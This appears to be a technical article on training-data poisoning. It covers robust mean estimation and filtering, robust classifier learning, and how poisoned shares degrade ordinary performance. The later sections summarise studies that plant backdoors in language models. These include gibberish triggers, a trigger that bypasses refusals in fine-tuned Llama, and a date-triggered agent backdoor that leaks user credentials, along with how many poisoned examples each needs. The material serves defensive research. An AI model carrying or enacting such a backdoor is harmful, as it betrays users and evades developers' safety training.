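Real examples usually contain many measurements. Let d be their number, and suppose the clean measurements are independent and Gaussian, each with a standard deviation of 1. (For linear classifiers, this d is one less than the VC dimension.) The error is the straight-line distance between the estimated averages and the true ones. Chen, Gao and Ren (2017), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, proved that the lowest achievable error under Huber contamination is of order

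√(d/n) + η.

More data reduce only the first term. With d = 100 and η = 1%, and ignoring constants, the sum is 0.11 at 10,000 examples, 0.02 at a million and 0.011 at 100 million. *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) notes that Huber contamination keeps the error above zero for covariances (which describe how measurements vary together) and linear regression as well as for averages, even when the clean data are Gaussian.

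Taking the median of each measurement separately does not achieve this rate. The adversary can plant examples that are far too large in every measurement, so the same 1% of examples shifts all d medians by about 0.013. By Pythagoras, the total shift is 0.013·√d, or 0.13 for 100 measurements and 1.3 for 10,000. According to Chen and colleagues, the best estimator keeps its ordinary rate when the number of planted examples is at most of order √(nd), while separate medians tolerate only about √n. In a million examples with d = 100, those limits are about 10,000 and 1,000.

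The statistician John Tukey devised the estimator that achieves the best rate. It returns a point that is close to the middle of the data along every direction, not just along the d axes. Poison can shift the middle by only about η in any one direction. Since the estimate's total error is itself a shift in some direction, that error is also of order η.

But there are infinitely many directions, and computing Tukey's median is NP-hard in general, which means no efficient method is known or expected. A version that checks a finite set of directions takes time that grows exponentially with d, and when d is 100, 2ᵈ is about 10³⁰. Peter Huber complained in 1997 that the robust methods then available could not handle even a regression with 2,000 examples and 50 measurements.

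### Why the floor depends on the clean data

The floor of order η depends on the learner knowing that the clean data are Gaussian. Suppose the learner knows only that their variance is at most 1, and sees a dataset in which 99% of the values are 0 and 1% are 10. If the 10s are genuine, the clean distribution has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.99, which is within the limit. If an adversary with η = 1% planted them, the clean mean is 0. Any estimate is off by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases. If the learner knew the clean data were Gaussian, it could discard the 10s, because genuine values ten standard deviations from the mean practically never occur.

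In general, clean data can contain values of about 1/√η with probability η, and the adversary can exploit them because adding or removing them changes the mean by √η. Diakonikolas and Kane give the following lower bounds on the error, in standard deviations and omitting constants.

| What the learner knows about the clean data | Order of the floor | η = 1% | η = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | η | 0.01 | 0.10 |
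| Extreme values no more common than in a Gaussian | η·√ln(1/η) | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √η | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Without assumptions about the clean distribution, estimating its mean from poisoned data can be impossible. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a family of distributions in which the mean is the only value that occurs repeatedly, and it has probability η. If no one tampers with the data, a learner can find the mean by waiting for a value to repeat. An adversary who can replace a share η of the examples removes every copy of that value and leaves no information about the mean.

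### Finding the direction of the damage

Deleting outliers and averaging the rest fails when each example has many measurements, because harmful examples need not look unusual individually. If d = 10,000, a typical clean example lies about √d = 100 standard deviations from the mean, since small deviations in 10,000 measurements add up. An adversary who controls η = 1% of the examples can place them all at that distance in a single direction. This moves the mean by 1% of 100, or one standard deviation. A rule that deletes distant examples can't remove the harmful ones without also deleting clean ones.

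If the adversary scattered its examples in random directions at that distance, they would be even harder to recognise, but their effects would mostly cancel. The learner therefore only needs to find groups of planted examples that shift the estimate in the same direction, and it can detect these groups because they increase the variance in that direction.

Suppose the planted examples make up a share η of the data and shift the mean by δ along some direction. On average, they must lie δ/η away from the true mean in that direction, so they add at least about η·(δ/η)² = δ²/η to the variance there. In the example, δ = 1 and η = 1%, so the variance is about 100 in the attacked direction and about 1 in every other direction.

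In 2016, two groups of researchers used this fact to give the first efficient robust estimators for high-dimensional averages. The method that people use most in practice is called filtering:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the current data.
2. Find the direction in which the data vary most. This is the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and standard software computes it quickly.
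3. If the variance in that direction is close to what clean data would have, return the mean and stop.
4. Otherwise, look at each example's position along that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are many more examples than clean data would have, remove those examples, and return to step 1.

The filter also removes some clean examples. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, with a suitable cut-off, at least two thirds of the examples removed in each round are planted, so the data become cleaner every time. The procedure must end because each round removes at least one example. When it ends, no direction has much excess variance, and the remaining planted examples can't shift the mean far.

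Poisoned examples that survive the filter can still shift the estimated mean a little. With η = 1%, the adversary can place its examples about 2.3 standard deviations out, where the most extreme 1% of clean examples begin. This adds only about 0.05 to the variance and moves the mean by 0.023. For clean data with Gaussian-like tails, the filter's guaranteed error is therefore of order η·√ln(1/η). For Gaussian data, this exceeds the floor of order η by a small factor, √ln(1/η). An efficient algorithm can avoid this factor if the adversary only adds examples. If the adversary also deletes examples, no algorithm in the broad class that uses the data only through approximate averages can avoid it in polynomial time.

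More data makes the filter's test more sensitive. Even without poison, chance makes some directions look more variable than others. With 10,000 measurements per example and 40,000 clean examples, the variance in the most variable direction is about 2.25 instead of 1, which could hide a substantial attack. With 100 million examples, it is about 1.02. The guarantee therefore requires a sample of order d/η², up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of measurements and η is the poisoned fraction, as Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) show in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*.

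The next table compares the estimators at η = 1% with unlimited Gaussian data, leaving out constants.

| Estimator | Order of error | d = 100 | d = 10,000 | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | Easy |
| Mean after deleting distant examples | η·√d | 0.1 | 1 | Easy |
| Median of each measurement | η·√d | 0.1 | 1 | Easy |
| Tukey's median | η | 0.01 | 0.01 | Impractical for large d |
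| Filtering | η·√ln(1/η) | 0.02 | 0.02 | Polynomial time |

### What filtering needs to know

The filter compares the variance of the data with that of clean data, so the user must know the clean variance in every direction. If clean data vary widely in one direction, a filter set for a variance of 1 will delete clean examples there. If the user knows only an upper bound σ² on the variance, the guarantee weakens to an error of order σ√η. The filter then draws its cut-off at random in a way that removes more planted examples than clean ones on average.

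The filter also takes η as an input, and η can't be determined from the data alone. When Diakonikolas and colleagues used the cut-offs from the proofs, their program removed no outliers in many realistic cases. They added a search that adjusts the cut-off until the filter removes between half and one and a half times the assumed share η.

With this change, the filter's error on artificial data was almost the same as that of averaging only the clean examples. The tests used η = 10%, between 100 and 400 measurements per example, and up to 400,000 examples. The errors of the sample mean, the mean after deleting distant examples and two other standard methods grew with the number of measurements. However, the planted examples came from a few fixed distributions, and an adversary who knew the filter could have hidden its examples better.

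A standard two-dimensional summary of genetic data from 1,387 Europeans resembles a map of Europe, with people from the same country close together. In one test, added noise destroyed this map and filtering largely restored it, but the filter also removed genuine data from some people, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset were from Turkey. In the data, a small group that differs from the majority looks much like an attack, so filters give the least protection to groups with the fewest examples.

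Users may also want a margin of error to judge how far to trust a robust estimate. According to *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026), researchers have studied margins of error under contamination much less than the estimates themselves.

### From averages to classifiers

Many training methods repeatedly compute how to change the model to reduce the loss on each example, then apply the average of those changes. Replacing that average with a robust estimate of the mean stops a few planted examples from controlling the update. Diakonikolas and Kane note that an efficient robust mean estimator can be used this way for almost any task that minimises an average loss.

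ERM achieves the error floors for deterministic classifiers, but it requires minimising the number of mistakes, which is harder than minimising a smooth loss. Even for linear classifiers, this problem is NP-hard. If only labels are wrong, a well-known alternative is to write the two labels as +1 and −1, find the low-degree polynomial whose values are closest to the labels on average, and use its sign as the prediction. This works if some low-degree polynomial is close to the true classifier on typical inputs.

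An adversary who can also replace inputs breaks this method, because polynomials grow very large far from the centre of the data. If the right polynomial contains the term 0.1x³, that term equals 100 million at x = 1,000. One planted input there can make the right polynomial appear worse than a polynomial that is wrong on a million genuine examples.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, solve this by filtering the inputs before fitting. The mean filter checks the variance in every direction, which is the average of a degree-two polynomial. Their filter also checks higher-degree polynomials. It looks for a polynomial that is small on average over a clean, unlabelled reference sample but has a large total over the training inputs. It removes the inputs where that polynomial is largest, and repeats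 until no such polynomial remains.

The most important case is the polynomial p² − 1, where p approximates the true classifier. The true labels are +1 or −1, so p² is close to 1 on nearly all clean inputs. After filtering, p² − 1 can't be large on average in the remaining data either. The surviving planted examples can then do little more harm than ordinary wrong labels.

The resulting error is at most 2η + ε under nasty noise. For example, suppose there are 1,000 examples and η = 5%. The adversary replaces 50 clean examples, and the learner may be wrong on all of those. Apart from a small initial loss, the filter removes at most one clean example for each planted one. If it removes 30 of the 50 planted examples, it therefore removes at most 30 clean ones, and the learner may be wrong on those too. The 20 remaining planted examples can cause about 20 more mistakes. The total is 50 + 30 +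 20 = 100 mistakes, which is 10%, or 2η. The total would be the same if the filter had removed a different number of planted examples.

This result was unexpected because many researchers believed that low-degree polynomial approximation helped only against wrong labels. It greatly reduces the running time for several classes of classifier. For example, if a positive label requires passing k linear tests and the target excess error is fixed, the running time falls from d raised to a power of about k⁶ to d raised to a power of about log k.

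The method needs information about the clean input distribution, which the reference sample provides, and that distribution must not produce extreme values too often. Gaussian data and uniformly random bit strings both qualify. Some such assumption seems unavoidable, since there is strong evidence that learning even linear classifiers from noisy data is intractable if the inputs can have any distribution.

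### When most of the data are planted

The same paper considers heavy contamination, in which the adversary can't remove clean examples but can add enough of its own to outnumber them. Let Q be the size of the whole dataset divided by the number of clean examples, and let L be the lowest error rate of any classifier in the class on the whole dataset. The algorithm guarantees an error of at most Q·L + ε.

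For example, suppose there are 10,000 clean examples and 30,000 planted ones, so that Q = 4. If 2,000 of the planted examples contradict the true classifier and the rest agree with it, the true classifier is wrong on 2,000 of 40,000 examples, or 5%. The bound on the error is then 4 × 5% = 20%, the same error rate as if all 2,000 mistakes were on the 10,000 clean examples. If 5,000 planted examples contradict the true classifier, the bound rises to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

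So a learner can still succeed when most of its data is poisoned. The damage depends on how many planted examples contradict the truth, compared with the number of clean examples. If all the planted examples contradict the truth and they make up a share η of the data, Q is 1/(1 − η) and L is at most η. The bound is then η/(1 − η), which is the known error floor for deterministic classifiers under malicious noise.

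Klivans and colleagues prove that for any non-trivial class, no learner can guarantee an error below half of Q·L, and for some classes, no learner can guarantee an error below Q·L. More planted data also increases computing time because the filter must be more selective to avoid deleting the clean minority, and for some classes this time grows exponentially with Q.

The algorithm also needs a stronger kind of approximation: two polynomials, one always above the true classifier and one always below it, that are close together on average. Some classes have no such pair of low degree. One example is the class of rules on d bits in which changing a 0 to a 1 never turns a positive answer into a negative one. Learning these rules takes time that grows roughly like 2 to the power √d under nasty noise, and a number of examples exponential in d under heavy contamination. Earlier methods for data with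 a poisoned majority addressed other tasks, such as regression, and usually returned a list of candidate answers or relied on a small trusted sample.

### Reaching the lowest error efficiently

When the clean distribution is known, Blanc's randomised classifier achieves the lowest possible error, η, under nasty noise, but it is not computationally efficient, even with empirical risk minimisation (ERM) as a subroutine. Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues presented an efficient algorithm in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (September 2026).

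In each round, their algorithm holds a weighted mixture of rules from the class and forms the classifier that follows the weighted majority. Like Blanc's method, it compares this classifier's disagreement with each rule against an estimate of how much the adversary must have changed if that rule were true. It runs ERM on reweighted data to find rules for which the disagreement is too large compared with the estimate, then gives those rules more weight. The final classifier answers each input with a majority classifier picked at random from all the rounds.

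Blanc had already shown that, averaged over the mixture, the disagreement exceeds the estimate by at most ε. The new step uses a guarantee from online optimisation, the study of repeated decisions made without knowing what comes next. A good online method does almost as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight, so here no single rule can have a much larger average excess than the mixtures did. This includes the true rule, although the algorithm never learns which one it is. The final classifier therefore disagrees with the true rule on little more than the share the adversary actually changed, which is at most η.

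The efficient algorithm needs more data than Blanc's. It takes on the order of d·ln(2/ε)/ε⁴ labelled examples, where d is again the VC dimension, while Blanc's takes on the order of d/ε². With d = 10 and ε = 10%, and ignoring constants, the efficient algorithm needs about 300,000 examples and Blanc's needs 1,000.

ERM is intractable for linear classifiers, so the paper gives a second algorithm that replaces ERM with polynomials and refilters the data in every round. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed the proof for the most general version. All earlier efficient algorithms had guarantees of 2η or worse, even for a single linear classifier on Gaussian data.

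"Efficient" is a technical term here. The table compares three algorithms for learning one linear classifier on uniformly random strings of d bits, and omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Guaranteed error | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues, November 2025 | A small power of η, plus ε | Polynomial in both d and 1/ε |
| Klivans and colleagues, 2025 | 2η + ε | d to a power of order 1/ε⁸ |
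| Klivans and colleagues, 2026 | η + ε | d to a power of order 1/ε² |

For ε = 10%, the last two powers are about 100 million and 100, so neither algorithm is practical at that accuracy. The algorithm from November 2025 was the first for this problem with a running time polynomial in both d and 1/ε, but its error guarantee is weak. For label-only corruption, the paper derives an error of order η^(1/25). Ignoring constants, this is 83% at η = 1% and falls below 50% only when η is less than about three in 100 million. The paper suggests that the exponent could be improved.

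If computing time is not a constraint, the 2026 algorithms are nearly optimal in the worst case. Robust methods can stop the damage from growing with the number of measurements or the size of the outliers, but they cannot reduce error below the error floor. That floor falls only if the poisoned share of the data falls or the learner gets trustworthy information about the labels.

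## How fast does ordinary performance fall as the poisoned share grows?

Error floors describe the worst possible attack, and most methods that achieve error close to these floors are too slow for large models. Developers who use ordinary training need to know how much worse a model gets on clean inputs when, say, 1% of its training data is poisoned, and whether the damage is proportional to the poisoned share.

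### Linear classifiers

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) trained a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes by the widest margin it can find, to tell apart two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, from 100 images. They then took an image of one digit, gave it the other digit's label, and adjusted its pixels to raise the error as far as they could. In the runs they describe, adding this one image to the training data raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Changing the label without adjusting the pixels raised the error much less.

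Poisoning 1% of the data raised error by ten points or more, far above 2η, the limit on ERM's error under nasty noise. That limit assumes plentiful data, but this training set had only 101 examples. Linear classifiers on its 784-pixel images have VC dimension 785, so many very different classifiers fit the examples about equally well, and one example can decide between them. An SVM's loss also grows with the size of each miss, so a badly placed example counts for more than one mistake. The attacker knew the whole training set, an assumption Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic.

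Later attacks did great harm on some datasets and little on others, even when the learner had no defence. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, explain much of this variation. They prove for Gaussian data that a linear learner can resist even the best attack if the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the attacker can place examples only within a small region. (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang had computed upper limits on the damage for individual datasets in 2017.)

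A simple linear rule shows why these conditions matter. Suppose there are 485 positive examples centred on +2 and 485 negative ones centred on −2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the learner assigns each input to the class whose average is nearer. Without poisoning, its error is 2.3%. An attacker then adds 30 examples labelled positive, so η = 3%. If they all lie at −10, the error rises to only 2.9%. If they all lie at −100, they pull the positive average below the negative one, and the error rises to 58%. If each class had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead, the examples at −10 would raise the error to only about 0.02%.

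### Neural networks

Neural networks are harder than SVMs to degrade by poisoning a small share of the training data. An attacker can use a formula to calculate how an SVM's solution changes when one example is added, but no such formula exists for a neural network, so the attacker has to predict the result of a whole training run. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) treats this as a game in which the attacker moves first and the learner responds. Its method generates tens of thousands of poisoned examples together, whereas most earlier methods produced them one at a time.

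A later attack called Gradient Canceling starts from the desired result. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) describes its aim as finding poisoned data for which a chosen set of parameters minimises the training loss. Each example pulls the parameters in the direction that would reduce its own loss, and training settles where the pulls cancel. At bad parameters, the clean examples pull towards better ones, and the poison has to balance them:

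η · (average pull of the poison) = (1 − η) · (average pull of the clean data).

To offset the clean data's gradient, the average poisoned gradient must be three times as large as the average clean gradient at η = 25%, and 99 times as large at η = 1%. Valid inputs may not be able to produce gradients that large. Near the best parameters, the clean gradients nearly cancel one another, so a little poison is enough to move the network, but only to slightly worse parameters.

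One stealthier kind of indiscriminate attack works only if the attacker controls the entire training set, according to the 2022 survey *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*.

### Random noise in training text

The usual measure of a language model's ordinary performance is its loss on held-out text. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, measured how this loss depends on the quality of the training data. They trained small language models on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In each dataset they spoiled between 0% and 50% of the text samples by replacing half the tokens in each with random ones. They fitted the results with

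loss = A/N^α + B/(D^β · Q^γ) + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and Q the share of samples left intact. The other letters are constants, with β ≈ 0.396 and γ ≈ 0.401 for these models. The fit implies the following increases in loss:

| Training tokens | 10% of samples spoiled | 50% of samples spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.042 | 0.31 |
| 1 billion | 0.017 | 0.13 |
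| 10 billion | 0.007 | 0.05 |

More data reduces the damage, and unlimited data would remove it, because E does not depend on Q. Like random label flips, the noise does not push the model toward any particular wrong answer.

In Subramanyam and colleagues' formula, spoiling samples has the same effect as multiplying the dataset size by Q^(γ/β). Since γ/β is about 1.01, spoiling 10% of the samples raises the loss about as much as deleting them. Translation models, whose spoiled samples had half their tokens blanked out, were more tolerant. Their γ/β is about 0.69, so spoiling 10% raises the loss about as much as deleting 7%. Subramanyam and colleagues conclude from γ being below 1 that models tolerate noise better than theory predicts, but γ applies to the loss, not to the amount of data.

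### Poisoned language models beside clean ones

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (September 2026) studied text that follows a consistent pattern. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on 8.7 to 39.9 billion tokens of web text. Each poisoned model had a clean counterpart with the same architecture, number of training tokens and training schedule. The poison consisted of short chats in which the user's message contained an unusual character repeated ten times. The reply was random characters in one set of runs and a French translation of English text in the other. They inserted these chats at random places between clean documents and measured η as a share of tokens.

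They compared the models by their perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. If the loss rises from 3.00 to 3.01, perplexity rises from 20.1 to 20.3, or by 1%. Writing Δ for this relative rise, they found that approximately

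Δ ≈ C · η^a,

where the exponent a was generally not a whole number.

The exponent a matters when a developer extrapolates from a test with a large poisoned share η to a realistic one. If perplexity rises by 1% at η = 5%, the predicted rise at η = 0.05% is 0.1% for a = 0.5, 0.01% for a = 1, and 0.001% for a = 1.5.

But no single exponent fits all models. Early in training, a was near 1; then it fell in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones. At the end of planned training, both C and a were higher for larger models. If the fits hold over a wide enough range, larger models are therefore more sensitive to heavy poisoning and less sensitive to very light poisoning.

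Two features of the design affect the size of Δ. The unusual character marks every poisoned chat, so a model can learn to produce gibberish or French only after that character. This probably protects its performance on clean text, though the experiment did not measure whether the character worked as a backdoor trigger. Both models in a pair also train on the same number of tokens, so the poisoned one trains on slightly less clean text, and part of the rise comes from that missing data.

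### Why smooth training predicts η²

Halder and colleagues prove that under common assumptions the damage should grow with the square of η. The argument is easiest to follow for a model with one parameter, x, whose clean loss is lowest at x = 0. Near its minimum a smooth loss looks like a parabola, ½hx², where h is its curvature. The loss on the poison generally has its minimum elsewhere, so at x = 0 it has some slope g. Training on the mixture settles where the slopes cancel:

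(1 − η)·h·x + η·g ≈ 0, so x ≈ −η·g/h.

The parameter moves in proportion to η. The clean loss then rises by

½hx² ≈ η²·g²/(2h).

With h = 1 and g = 10, poisoning 0.1% of the data moves x by 0.01 and adds 0.00005 to the loss. Poisoning 1% moves x by 0.1 and adds 0.005, so the added loss grows a hundredfold when the poisoned share grows tenfold.

The proof covers any number of parameters, with a matrix of curvatures in place of h. It assumes unlimited data, a loss that a power series can describe, positive curvature in every direction, and a poison distribution that stays the same as η changes. Under these assumptions, the excess loss is also a power series in η, so it contains only whole-number powers. The linear term is zero because the clean loss has zero slope at its minimum. A truly fractional exponent therefore means one of the assumptions fails.

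This is consistent with the error floors for classification, which grow in proportion to η, because those floors allow a different task for each η. In Kearns and Li's construction, the disputed input makes up η/(1 − η) of the clean distribution, so the hardest task changes with the poisoned share. Halder and colleagues' result keeps the task fixed as η shrinks. If an adversary could choose the task for each η, it could pick one whose curvature h is about equal to η, and the damage η²·g²/(2h) would become about ηg²/2, which is linear in η.

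The error rate doesn't rise smoothly with the poisoned share η either. If the disputed input makes up 1% of the clean distribution, ERM's error stays at zero until η reaches about 1% and then jumps to 1%. The two results for Gaussian averages agree when expressed in the same units, because a distance of order η from the true mean is a squared error of order η².

### Heavy tails and clipping

Halder and colleagues get fractional exponents by combining heavy-tailed data with a limit on how much any one example can count. In heavy-tailed data, extreme values are rare but not negligible. The chance of a value above u falls only like u^(−q), so a smaller q means more extreme values. With q = 4, about one value in 10,000 is above 10.

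Suppose a learner estimates an average and replaces every value above some level τ with τ. This clipping limits what a planted example can contribute, so the poison shifts the estimate by about ητ. It also cuts genuine extremes, which lowers the estimate by about τ^(−(q−1)). A low τ loses more of the genuine signal, and a high τ lets in more poison. The best compromise makes the two errors about equal, at τ = η^(−1/q), and the squared error is then of order

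η^(2 − 2/q).

The power series argument fails here because the best τ depends on a fractional power of η. For very large q, extreme values practically disappear and the exponent of η in the squared error returns to 2. At q = 2, the squared error is of order η, so the distance is of order √η. No learner can guarantee a smaller order of error if it knows only that the data's variance is bounded.

### The effect of ample data

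Halder and colleagues solve a regression problem with many parameters to see how the amount of data matters. Each example gives information about one parameter, chosen at random, and the strength of that information follows a heavy-tailed distribution. Poisoned examples have labels shifted by an amount proportional to τ. The learner uses the τ that minimises the damage.

First suppose that the ratio of parameters to examples stays fixed, with five examples per parameter on average. At η = 1%, about 5% of the parameters receive a poisoned example. These parameters have too few clean examples to outweigh it, so their estimates are off by about τ, which gives a squared error of about τ². The other 95% are unaffected. The average squared error from poisoning is therefore of order ητ², compared with (ητ)² in the previous calculation. Clipping adds an error of order τ^(−q), and choosing τ to minimize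 the sum gives a total error of order η^(q/(q+2)).

Now suppose the number of examples per parameter grows without limit before η becomes small. Every parameter then receives the same mixture of 99% clean and 1% poisoned examples. The clean examples dilute the poison, so the damage is of order η^(2−2/q), as it is when estimating a single average.

For q = 4, the exponents are 2/3 and 3/2. Ignoring constants, the excess loss is:

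| Poisoned share (η) | Fixed ratio of parameters to data, η^(2/3) | Ample data, η^(3/2) | Smooth loss, η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.032 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.046 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.000001 |

When the poisoned share η is 1%, ample data reduces the damage from 0.046 to 0.001, but adding more data at the same η doesn't reduce it further. Removing poison also helps more when data is ample. Cutting η to a tenth then reduces the damage about 32-fold, compared with less than fivefold at a fixed ratio.

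The amount of data that counts as ample depends on the poisoned share, η. With 1,000 examples per parameter and η = 1%, each parameter receives about ten poisoned examples, and the ample-data exponent is a reasonable guide. At η = 0.01%, about nine in ten parameters receive none, and the smaller exponent applies. A power law fitted at high poisoned shares may therefore underestimate the damage at low ones.

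Simulations matched both exponents for q between 1.5 and 4. The order of the two exponents reverses when q is below about 1.24, where extreme values are so common that clipping reduces performance more when data is ample.

### From the solvable model to language models

Language models don't clip examples in this way, but Halder and colleagues argue that stopping training after a limited time has a similar effect. They approximate the loss late in training by a parabola in each direction, with curvature h. Where h is large, training reaches the minimum, and the distance moved is proportional to 1/h. Where h is very small, training stops before reaching the minimum, and the distance is proportional to the training time T. Limited training therefore clips 1/h at about T. This clipping follows mathematically from the approximation if the optimiser's internal scaling also stays constant.

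The remaining steps are hypotheses. One is that 1/h is heavy-tailed, meaning that a language model has many nearly flat directions. Halder and colleagues tested this on one model with 168 million parameters, trained on up to 3 billion tokens, and found a heavy tail with an exponent of about 0.33, although the calculation was numerically unreliable over part of the range. They also assume that the clean signal and the poison are spread over the flat directions according to particular power laws.

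The most questionable assumption is about training time. The fractional exponent appears only if the training time T grows in proportion to a power of 1/η, and Halder and colleagues assume that their training runs were about the right length. For any fixed T, their formula for the excess loss is the sum of a term proportional to η and a term proportional to η². The linear term can arise because training stops before the model reaches the minimum of the clean loss.

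Such a sum can look like a fractional power. For example, η + 50η² grows 31-fold as η rises from 0.6% to 6%, so fitting a power law would give an exponent of about 1.5. Measured exponents between 1 and 2 may therefore not require heavy tails. Exponents below 1, like those of the smaller models late in training, can't come from this sum and need another explanation. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that the link to language models is unproven and that small poisoned shares need more experiments. Those experiments could distinguish the two explanations, because the sum becomes proportional to η when η is small enough, while a true fractional power keeps the same exponent.

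## Does adding clean data cancel the effect of poisoned examples?

Enough clean data can outweigh a fixed number of poisoned examples if both affect the same predictions. A backdoor may be harder to outweigh. If its trigger is a string that hardly anyone would type, nearly all the training examples that contain it come from the attacker.

Suppose an attacker plants k documents with the trigger, a developer collects n clean documents, and a share p of clean documents contain the trigger by chance. Among all documents with the trigger, the poisoned share is then

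k / (k + p·n).

For k = 250, this gives:

| Clean documents | Poisoned share of all documents | Poisoned share of documents with the trigger, if p is one in a billion | The same, if p is one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.0025% | 99.996% | 20% |
| 100 million | 0.00025% | 99.96% | 2.4% |
| 1 billion | 0.000025% | 99.6% | 0.25% |

Adding clean data dilutes a backdoor whose trigger is common, but if the trigger is rare, the added data contains almost no evidence about it.

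This might explain why a backdoor would resist dilution, but it assumes the model learns about triggered inputs separately from everything else. A neural network uses the same parameters for all inputs, so training on clean text may undo part of what it learned from the poisoned documents scattered among millions of clean ones. If the explanation is complete, the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs should not depend on the amount of clean data, and clean data without the trigger should neither weaken nor strengthen the backdoor. Experiments support the first prediction fairly well, but not the second.

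### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

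The backdoor made models produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this effect by comparing the perplexity of the text each model generated with and without the trigger. When perplexity rose by more than 50, the text was visibly broken.

With 100 poisoned documents, the backdoor failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 420,000 tokens, which is a very different share of each dataset:

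| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The models also acquired the backdoor at about the same stage of training. Halfway through training, every model had processed about half of the poisoned documents, but the largest had processed over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

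In these runs, though, the larger models were also trained on more data. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have offset some of the dilution of the poisoned examples. The runs with half and double the data separate the effect of dataset size from that of model size, but only over a fourfold range of dataset sizes. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that model size may have contributed to the result.

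In their fine-tuning experiments, they kept the model fixed and varied the amount of clean data much more. They trained the openly available Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. When they increased the ordinary instruction data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the backdoor's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The models still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger, and Llama performed about as well on standard tests as a version fine-tuned without poison.

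The additional data in these tests were harmless requests. Each dataset also contained harmful requests paired with refusals, always in the same number as the poisoned examples. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated clean data do not weaken this backdoor, but it did not test whether adding many more refusals would.

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that switches a model's output from English to German. They continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Again, the attack had similar success rates on models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch (the group of examples used for one update). They suggest that a model has to be updated on poisoned data a certain number of times, so crowding the examples into fewer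 batches wastes some of them.

The largest model in this study had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The backdoors were also simple, and Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to those that trigger low-stakes behaviour. More complicated behaviour might need more poisoned examples.

### A higher threshold for a harder task

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor in a model that completes software tasks by issuing commands. When the system date is in 2026, the model does what the user asked and also issues a command that leaks the user's credentials. To find out how many poisoned examples this takes, they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if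 the model issued the extra command on at least 90% of triggered requests.

No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when nearly half the data was poisoned. Installation became common from about 1,000, so 250 poisoned examples aren't enough for every backdoor. The sweep doesn't show why this backdoor needed more, but the task was harder in at least two ways. The model had to reproduce an exact command and distinguish 2026 from the other years in the clean examples.

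Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the count matters and the share does not. Grouped by share, their results are:

| Poisoned share | Runs | Runs that installed the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 18 | 0 |
| 15–25% | 29 | 2 |
| 25–35% | 48 | 22 |
| 35–45% | 17 | 6 |
| 45–55% | 25 | 12 |
| 55–65% | 20 | 17 |
| 65–100% | 4 | 4 |

They describe this as no steady trend because the success rate drops between the 25–35% and 35–45% ranges, but it rises overall from zero to 100%. The number of poisoned examples could explain much of that rise, since runs with a higher poisoned share usually also had more poisoned examples. For instance, runs with a share below 15% could have had at most about 560 poisoned examples, which is too few for the attack to succeed at any share.

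The stronger evidence is that small numbers of poisoned examples failed even when they made up a large share of the data. But the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with 100-fold in the fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues. Every run also went through its data twice, so runs with more clean data trained for longer, which could have hidden some of the clean data's diluting effect.

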